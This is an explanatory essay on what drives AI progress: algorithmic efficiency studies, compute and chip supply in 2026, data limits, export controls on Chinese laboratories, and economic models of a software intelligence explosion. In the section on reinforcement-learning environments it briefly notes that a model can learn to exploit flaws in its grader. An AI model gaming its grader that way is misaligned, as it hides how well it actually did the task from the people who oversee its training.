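All these studies infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that can't be explained by compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible. They ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

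Most of the changes improved training efficiency only slightly. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer formula for each unit's output made it 1.17 times as efficient. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains, just under twofold each, came from the Adam optimizer and from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size.

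The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. The separate results, multiplied together, implied that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the actual figure was 1.33. They compared testing one old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The other parts wouldn't suit the engine, so it would do worse than in a Model T, and the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

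They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At this small scale, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient. Judging by other papers, innovations they had not tested, such as better ways of splitting text into tokens, might add somewhat less than another factor of ten. That makes the total gain less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

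### Why some gains grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The loss fell faster for transformers as compute increased. With C for the number of training operations, and leaving out the loss that no model can avoid, the fitted curves were:

transformer: loss = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

Setting the two equal gives the amount of compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

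LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.388

The formula gives a ratio of about 6 for a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations and about 23 for one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, close to the 26 measured in the experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 2.4, so it reaches about 8,000 at 10²³ operations. The measured benefit of this one invention kept growing for years because companies kept training bigger transformers.

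A better division of compute between model size and training text also mattered more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from Kaplan's recommendation to Hoffmann's reduced the compute needed by nearly a factor of ten at 2 × 10²³ operations. They used the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With the corrected constants, the reduction is about a factor of five.

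The first version of their paper accounted for a total 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A revised version lowered this to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the revised gain came from the transformer and the better division of compute.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of the compute at which the team applied the results. Changing the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a measured point. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have worked much harder on tuning large transformers. The final experiments took only three days on eight chips, so a richer laboratory could test the result at a larger scale.

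The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In tests on speech, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did. Some later innovations may also help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, save a constant factor of 2 in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the saving grows with compute, with estimates of 7 and 20 times for large training runs.

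### Dividing the credit again

If algorithms help more at larger scale, the 56% and 44% shares in the worked example can't both be independent contributions. Some of the gain requires both better algorithms and more compute, as in the SAT experiment.

Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how large this joint part might be. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for frontier models, where compute was growing. If everyone had kept training with 10¹⁸ operations, the same innovations would have raised it only 155-fold, which is about half the frontier gain on a logarithmic scale.

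Applied to the worked example, this means that the threefold yearly gain in efficiency consists of two roughly equal parts. Better algorithms would have delivered a gain of about 1.7 times even without more compute. The other 1.7 times came from using those algorithms in bigger training runs:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, with the old algorithms | 4 | 56% |
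| Better algorithms, with the old amount of compute | 1.7 | 22% |
| Better algorithms made more valuable by more compute | 1.7 | 22% |

Compute's share of progress is 78% if the last row is credited to compute, and the original 56% if it is credited to algorithms. If physical compute stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year by the standard calculation, which credits the row to algorithms, but it would grow only 1.7 times a year if the row were credited to compute. Even 1.7 is probably too high for a period without a breakthrough, because the switch to transformers produced most of the 155-fold gain.

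*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual practice of multiplying algorithmic quality by training compute. As an extreme alternative, it considers a model in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them.

The choice of base year also matters much more now. Suppose a company invents nothing from now on and only trains bigger mixture-of-experts transformers each year. Its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow about 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but not at all if measured against an ordinary transformer, assuming the constant factor of two. Steady past progress is therefore poor evidence that researchers have been making discoveries at a steady rate.

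### Better data that looks like better algorithms

A new model may need less compute to reach the same score because its designers improved its training text rather than the network. Ho and colleagues could not separate these two causes. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain comes from data, though it also points to recent improvements in network design and optimizers.

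*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, directly tested how much data and model design each contributed to training efficiency. The researchers combined publicly known ways of building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public collections of text from the same years. They trained these combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest text as with the 2019 text, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest model design as with the 2019 design. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

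Together the two changes improved efficiency 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains would give 44, about three times as much, so here too the gains overlapped.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of benchmark can affect the result. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages recommended by Reddit users. The benchmark's questions were in ordinary English, much like those web pages. A test of programming or chemistry might well have favoured the Pile.

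The test may overstate how much data matters for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Many improvements in model design were also meant to keep large training runs from failing, and an experiment with 10¹⁹ operations is too small to measure that benefit. But better data helps explain Ho's observation that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little.

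### Learning from a bigger model

Some of the apparent savings come from uncounted compute. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the small model's training would suggest a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though the small model could not have existed without the larger one.

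With distillation, catching up with the best models therefore takes less computation than improving on them. If a company has used at most 10²⁵ operations to train a model, distillation can give it a model of about the same ability for fewer operations, but there is no better teacher from which to train the next one. Distillation can therefore distort estimates based on how quickly low-compute models match old scores, such as MIRI's, more than it distorts measurements at the frontier. Training a small model on text written by a larger one has a similar effect.

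### Gains after pretraining

Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, as did Gundlach and colleagues. Since then, companies have made some of their largest improvements by further training pretrained models to reason. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Measurements of pretraining omit these gains, so they understate recent progress.

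A complete estimate would have to include the compute companies use in the later stages, but they rarely publish that figure. A reasoning model also takes more compute to run, because it writes many more tokens for each answer. Counting its gain as a tenfold saving in training compute leaves out this extra compute.

Forethought suspects that these methods also work better at larger scale, because a small model may succeed too rarely to learn much from its successes. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect of scale on them the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

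### Better chips, more chips and more money

Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the speed of the chips rose 1.41 times, their number 1.69 times and the length of training runs 1.53 times. On a logarithmic scale, that gives faster chips about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the measured total of 4.2, because developers didn't report every figure for every model.)

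Applying these proportions to the original worked example gives:

| Source of growth | Share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | 15% |
| More chips | 23% |
| Longer training runs | 18% |
| Better algorithms | 44% |

Hernandez and Brown's figures give nearly the same answer for an earlier period. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, and they estimated that algorithms became 25 times as efficient. Moore's law would have made chips about 8 times better in those six years. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for 13% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms account for 20%, and the remaining two-thirds came from spending more and using more chips at once.

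The number of chips depends partly on their price, so the growth can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, and higher spending accounted for 78% of the growth. Epoch AI separately reports a similar rate for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

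If "faster hardware" means faster chips or cheaper calculation, it explains roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute and perhaps a seventh of the growth in effective compute. Companies got most of their extra compute by spending more money, whereas Moravec expected most of the growth to come from cheaper electronics.

Better chips can make a large practical difference even if they account for a small share of the growth. If chips have kept improving 1.41 times a year since 2018, a company still using 2018 chips in 2026 would need about 16 times as many as a company using new ones. It would also have to power and connect them all. Investors might have been less willing to fund ever bigger training runs if each calculation had stayed as expensive as before.

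Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, companies would have to add chips even faster.

Some software improvements don't fit neatly under either hardware or algorithms. FlashAttention reorganises part of a transformer's calculations so that it performs about the same number of operations but spends less time moving data. Measured in training FLOP, there is no gain, although the same chips finish sooner. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public contest that rewards such improvements. Programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For the largest models, Epoch AI has only 22 estimates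 of how fully developers use their chips, and these suggest an improvement of about 10% a year.

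## Is computing power what limits AI progress in 2026?

Companies got most of their extra training compute by spending more, and in 2026 they are trying to buy more than the industry can supply. Even with this shortage, compute is the main limit on AI progress only if adding compute alone would speed progress more than adding researchers, adding data or improving methods.

### Who has the chips and what they use them for

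The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch AI still put the growth rate at fivefold a year in November 2026. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, from 2025. Chip supply is growing more slowly, with the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs are also getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these two trends explain only 3.5-fold growth a year. The rest probably comes in large part from the leading laboratories using a growing share of the world's chips.

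Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these laboratories had at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Laboratory | Compute (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
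| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. It was still only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five together probably had less than half, according to Epoch AI.

These totals are large compared with a single training run. OpenAI's chips, running at 25% of their peak speed, could have repeated the training of Grok 4 in about two weeks. Laboratories are short of compute because of everything else they want to do with their chips. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. If final training runs still took about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, those runs used only about 5% of the company's compute, and experiments and other research used about 45%.

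Anthropic leans further towards research. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers.

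### What limits the supply

An AI chip combines parts from several suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for nearly all the leading designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another so the processor can fetch data quickly. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. None of these parts can replace another, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be finished.

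People in the industry have disagreed about what is scarcest. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its memory output for all of 2026. At about the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked power and finished buildings. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers considered TSMC's chips the bottleneck and wanted him to fix that before he worried about electricity. Each company may have been right about its own situation, since a firm that has secured enough chips can then run short of buildings to put them in.

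OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 needed 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. At the current rate, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows almost sevenfold in that time, so a company has to commit to a site long before the chips for it exist. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Much of the supply for 2028 therefore depends on decisions that companies have already made, and more spending cannot add much to this year's supply.

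Money matters more for later years. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic described the market for compute as "intensely competitive". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed $542–567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of its compute but also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own needs first. It has therefore agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and to lease capacity in new data centres for $125.2 billion over five years. Together with the $542–567 billion, these agreements come to about $800 billion, the total given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026)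 points out that the company has to pay for the compute even if its customers leave.

OpenAI may be closer to a financial limit. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had previously forecast, and cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion. These figures come from non-Chinese press reports summarised in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

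### Why high demand is weak evidence about research

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua. Many companies clearly want more chips, but many of those chips will be used to answer customers' questions, and others will go to companies that do no frontier research. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This demand would keep chips scarce even if researchers had all the compute they could use.

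Buyers' own choices are more informative. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If less than a third of that compute served customers, as in the half-year as a whole, each dollar of it brought in more than six dollars. With demand so high, Anthropic could probably have sold some of its research capacity at a good price. It kept most of its compute for research anyway, which suggests that its managers expect a great deal from extra experiments. (They could be wrong, or mainly afraid of falling behind.)

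SpaceXAI is a counterexample, because its parent company built the largest known data centre and then rented capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. It may have needed the money, but a laboratory whose progress depended above all on more chips would have had a strong reason to keep them. The laboratories' results also didn't match their ranking by compute. Anthropic ranked third in compute at the end of 2025, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic acquired much more compute during 2026.

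So the answer probably differs by company. Extra chips would help Anthropic's research more than SpaceXAI's, and OpenAI might first need the money to pay for them.

### Text, graders, researchers and reliability

High-quality text is the most familiar rival constraint. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

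6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

That is about 54 times the compute of Grok 4, which would take about two and a half years to reach if compute grows fivefold each year. Companies that train smaller models on more text will reach that point sooner, and those that reuse text or generate their own will reach it later. Research suggests that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss in performance. The total amount of text may therefore not have limited anyone yet, though good text on a specialised subject can run out much earlier.

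The shortage of training tasks for reinforcement learning looks more pressing. To learn from its own attempts, a model needs an environment, such as a copy of a company's software in which to do a job, and a grader that checks whether the job was done. Both take skilled work to build, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the grader. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, about a quarter of what the company spent on compute for training in 2025.

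This kind of training has produced large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. More pretraining compute alone had not produced progress that fast. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. Better graders give a laboratory a new way to use chips, so a shortage of either graders or chips can make more of the other less useful.

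Anthropic argued that if pretraining were limited, laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the time looking for better training methods. If they succeeded, a limit on pretraining compute alone would slow them less than its size suggests.

Skilled researchers are scarce too. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. High pay doesn't prove that people are a tighter limit than chips, though. Someone who directs experiments costing a billion dollars can be worth $100 million if their judgement makes those experiments 10% more productive, so abundant compute raises the price of talent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats the two as partners, because nobody can test an idea without chips, and chips add nothing until somebody has an idea to test. He uses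 a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these exponents, doubling research labour speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling compute speeds it up by 37%. Progress can therefore speed up even if only one of the two grows. But the exponents are assumptions, and a small change in them would give doubling compute the larger effect.

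Poor reliability can also limit an AI company's computing power indirectly. Revenue pays for chips and helps persuade investors to pay for more, so a product that customers don't trust can leave the company short of compute a year or two later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 to a cool reception. The investor Matt Shumer, who had tested it early, called it almost unusable for really complicated work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had much to do to make its models easier to work with. In October OpenAI had expected annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, but at the end of November it was still about $50 billion after two nearly flat months, although more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT.

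### Chinese laboratories under export controls

A direct test would be to cut some researchers' supply of chips and change nothing else. The United States did roughly this in October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips. A year later the US government restricted the H800 too, and it has changed the rules several times since. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

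DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in 2024. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier experiments. V3 was a mixture-of-experts model that used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken more than ten times as many, but V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. In January 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier.

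Some of that saving came from working around the restrictions. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the calculations so that chips could exchange data while they computed, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. This is good evidence that scarcity can push people towards efficient methods, but poor evidence that it speeds progress overall, because without the restrictions the same engineers could have used those 20 units for arithmetic and their own time for something else.

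The people who built these models did not think they had enough compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In the same interview he said Chinese companies also lagged in know-how, estimating that their best methods needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. In their December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek's researchers attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less compute in training than the leading companies, and said they planned to use more. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation.

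By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI had put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That is close to what the difference in compute would predict. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grew 12-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute and equally good methods would be

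log 7 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.8 years

behind, or between nine and ten months. On this reckoning, compute matters a good deal, but because everything else is improving so fast, even a sevenfold disadvantage costs less than a year.

The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because national totals are a poor guide to individual laboratories. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million, which are 23 and 35 times less. Gaps that large would predict a lag of well over a year. Yet in a test by Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. These small budgets also reflect how much money Z.ai and MiniMax could raise, so export controls can't fully explain the difference.

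Chinese laboratories have also been able to learn from American ones, which probably shortens their lag. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A laboratory that learns this way should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was not much higher than OpenAI's, and without one expensive video model MiniMax's would have been similar too. Three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds.Noting how quickly companies follow the leaders also can't show how much slower the leaders themselves would have been with a seventh of their chips.

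### Why more chips can't always replace faster ones

DeepSeek's trouble with slow connections is a mild form of a problem that affects every large training run. In each training step, a batch of text passes through the network's layers in order, corrections pass back through them in reverse, and the weights change. Thousands of chips can share the work within a step by taking different pieces of text or different parts of the weight tables. But however many chips there are, they must still calculate the layers in order and finish each step before starting the next.

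*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far a training run can be spread out before this becomes a problem.

One difficulty is fetching data from memory. At low precision, an H100 can multiply and add about 299 pairs of numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number it fetches hundreds of times, which requires multiplying tables with at least about 900 rows and columns. Splitting the work among more chips gives each one smaller tables, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

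The chips also have to exchange results. As a cluster grows, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to send and receive. Once the network is the bottleneck, the share of time each chip spends on useful work falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips do only four times as much work, because each is half as efficient. A single chip eight times faster in every respect, including memory and connections, would do eight times as much.

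Larger batches would give more chips something to do, but they help less and less:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale depends on how much the useful correction varies between pieces of text. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch size raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation brings only a third more progress.

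Delays within each training step set the absolute limit on the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, each requiring four multiplications in sequence per step, and a minimum of 9 millionths of a second for each multiplication and the communication around it. A step then takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on at most 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By the 6ND rule, training such a model takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. A larger run of this kind would not finish in three months even with an unlimited number of chips.

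| Compute in a three-month run | Predicted effect with the technology of 2024 |
|---|---|
| up to about 10²⁸ | chips can stay busy |
| about 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ | chips spend more and more time idle, unless the cluster has specialised fast connections |
| about 10³⁰ to 10³¹ | delays leave chips idle even with fast connections |
| above about 10³¹ | impossible |

The problem begins at 10²⁸ operations, only 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs would reach that level less than two years from 2025. By the estimate above, they would also run short of fresh public text at nearly the same point.

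Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe both thresholds as uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred, because small errors in the assumptions have large effects. The compute threshold at which chips start to go idle grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one before reaching it. If the useful batch size grows faster with scale than they assumed, or if wide networks with few layers work well, the threshold could be about a thousand times higher. They expected better connections to raise it by at most a factor of a hundred. Their model also leaves out some of the data that real networks move, which would make the true limits lower.

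Faster arithmetic can reduce the number of systems a model can be split across efficiently if the connections between systems don't speed up as much. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 system did about three times as much arithmetic per second as the A100 system before it, but its connections to other systems were only twice as fast. Each system therefore needed a bigger piece of the model to stay busy, so a given model could keep fewer systems busy. Nvidia has since started selling racks in which 72 chips share fast connections.

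The difference between fast chips and many chips also matters when people use a model. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory for each one. More chips can serve more people, but how quickly one person gets an answer depends heavily on how fast the chips' memory and connections are. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer hardware can improve this speed much more than one would expect from its FLOP/s, so counts of H100-equivalents may understate what recent chips can do.

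Reinforcement learning on long tasks combines the two problems. Suppose an agent needs six hours to finish a job, and the model learns from one round of attempts before it starts the next. A hundred rounds take 25 days. More chips allow more attempts in each round, but each round still takes six hours. Laboratories can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the model has finished learning from the last round, but it then trains on attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. A chip that ran the agent twice as fast would save up to twelve days without that compromise, provided the agent spent most of the six hours on its own calculations rather than waiting for other programs.

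## Can better research make up for limited computing power?

A laboratory that can't get more or faster chips can still look for algorithms that make better use of the chips it has. Until recently, only people could do that research. AI systems now do part of it, and because software can be copied, a company might one day have the equivalent of a million researchers. If its hardware stayed the same, would its algorithms improve much faster, or would most of those researchers be waiting to run experiments?

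People who expect rapid acceleration describe a feedback loop they call a software intelligence explosion. AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or smarter systems, which then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention an early and very small example, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Whether such gains can build on one another without new hardware depends largely on how well research labour can replace compute.

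### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A constant-elasticity production function combines research labour, L, and compute for experiments, K:

research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The two halves give labour and compute equal weight, and both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

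Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, and research input rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its starting level. At an elasticity of 1, it rises to √100 = 10 times that level. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and it rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2 times.

| Elasticity | Research input with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
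|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can raise progress only up to a ceiling. The extreme case is an elasticity of zero, as in the hypothetical laboratory where doubling the staff only made the queue longer. Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's progress has an elasticity of 1, so it has no ceiling.

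The ceiling also depends on the weights, which roughly correspond to each input's share of current research spending. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling is 5.7 if compute has half the weight, 2.8 if it has two-thirds, and about 16 if it has a third.

### When progress speeds itself up

A larger research input raises the speed of progress, but the speed also depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Whitfill and Wu use this equation:

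speed of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research input)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is 1, a constant research input improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, that percentage shrinks as the easy ideas run out.

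Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let a fixed number of chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which progress keeps accelerating:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + λ × labour's weight > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

For example, let φ be 0.4 and λ be 0.8, with equal weights. With an elasticity above 1, the sum is 1.2, so progress accelerates. At exactly 1, the sum is 0.8, so AI speeds research up for a while but the feedback fades. Below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

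Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research, λ ÷ (1 − φ), which must exceed 1 for an explosion even if compute is no obstacle. They used OpenAI's growth since the release of ChatGPT. Its yearly spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, and with natural logarithms of the growth rates, the returns are:

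1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is almost at the threshold. But if compute stops growing and the elasticity is 1, only labour still contributes, with a third of the weight, and the figure drops to about 0.32. Their other estimates, which used the number of published papers as the input, mostly started above 1 and also fell below 1 after this correction.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The corrected figure would be about 0.66 with Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold a year, and 1.1 with 50-fold, the top of his range. The calculation also leaves out the research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefits from. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this outside research has grown more slowly. If so, the true returns are higher.

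### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two for the research it wanted to do. Under this assumption, a company raises its compute per employee by about σ percent when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

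If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee rises sixfold at an elasticity of 2.58, so the company spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. At an elasticity of 0.5, compute per employee rises by only 41%, and wages take a larger share of the budget.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Pay figures came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used the cost of renting the chips each company probably had.

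The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and people was 2.58 when compute was counted in plain operations. Compute had become far cheaper relative to pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. Companies behave this way when compute is a good substitute for people.

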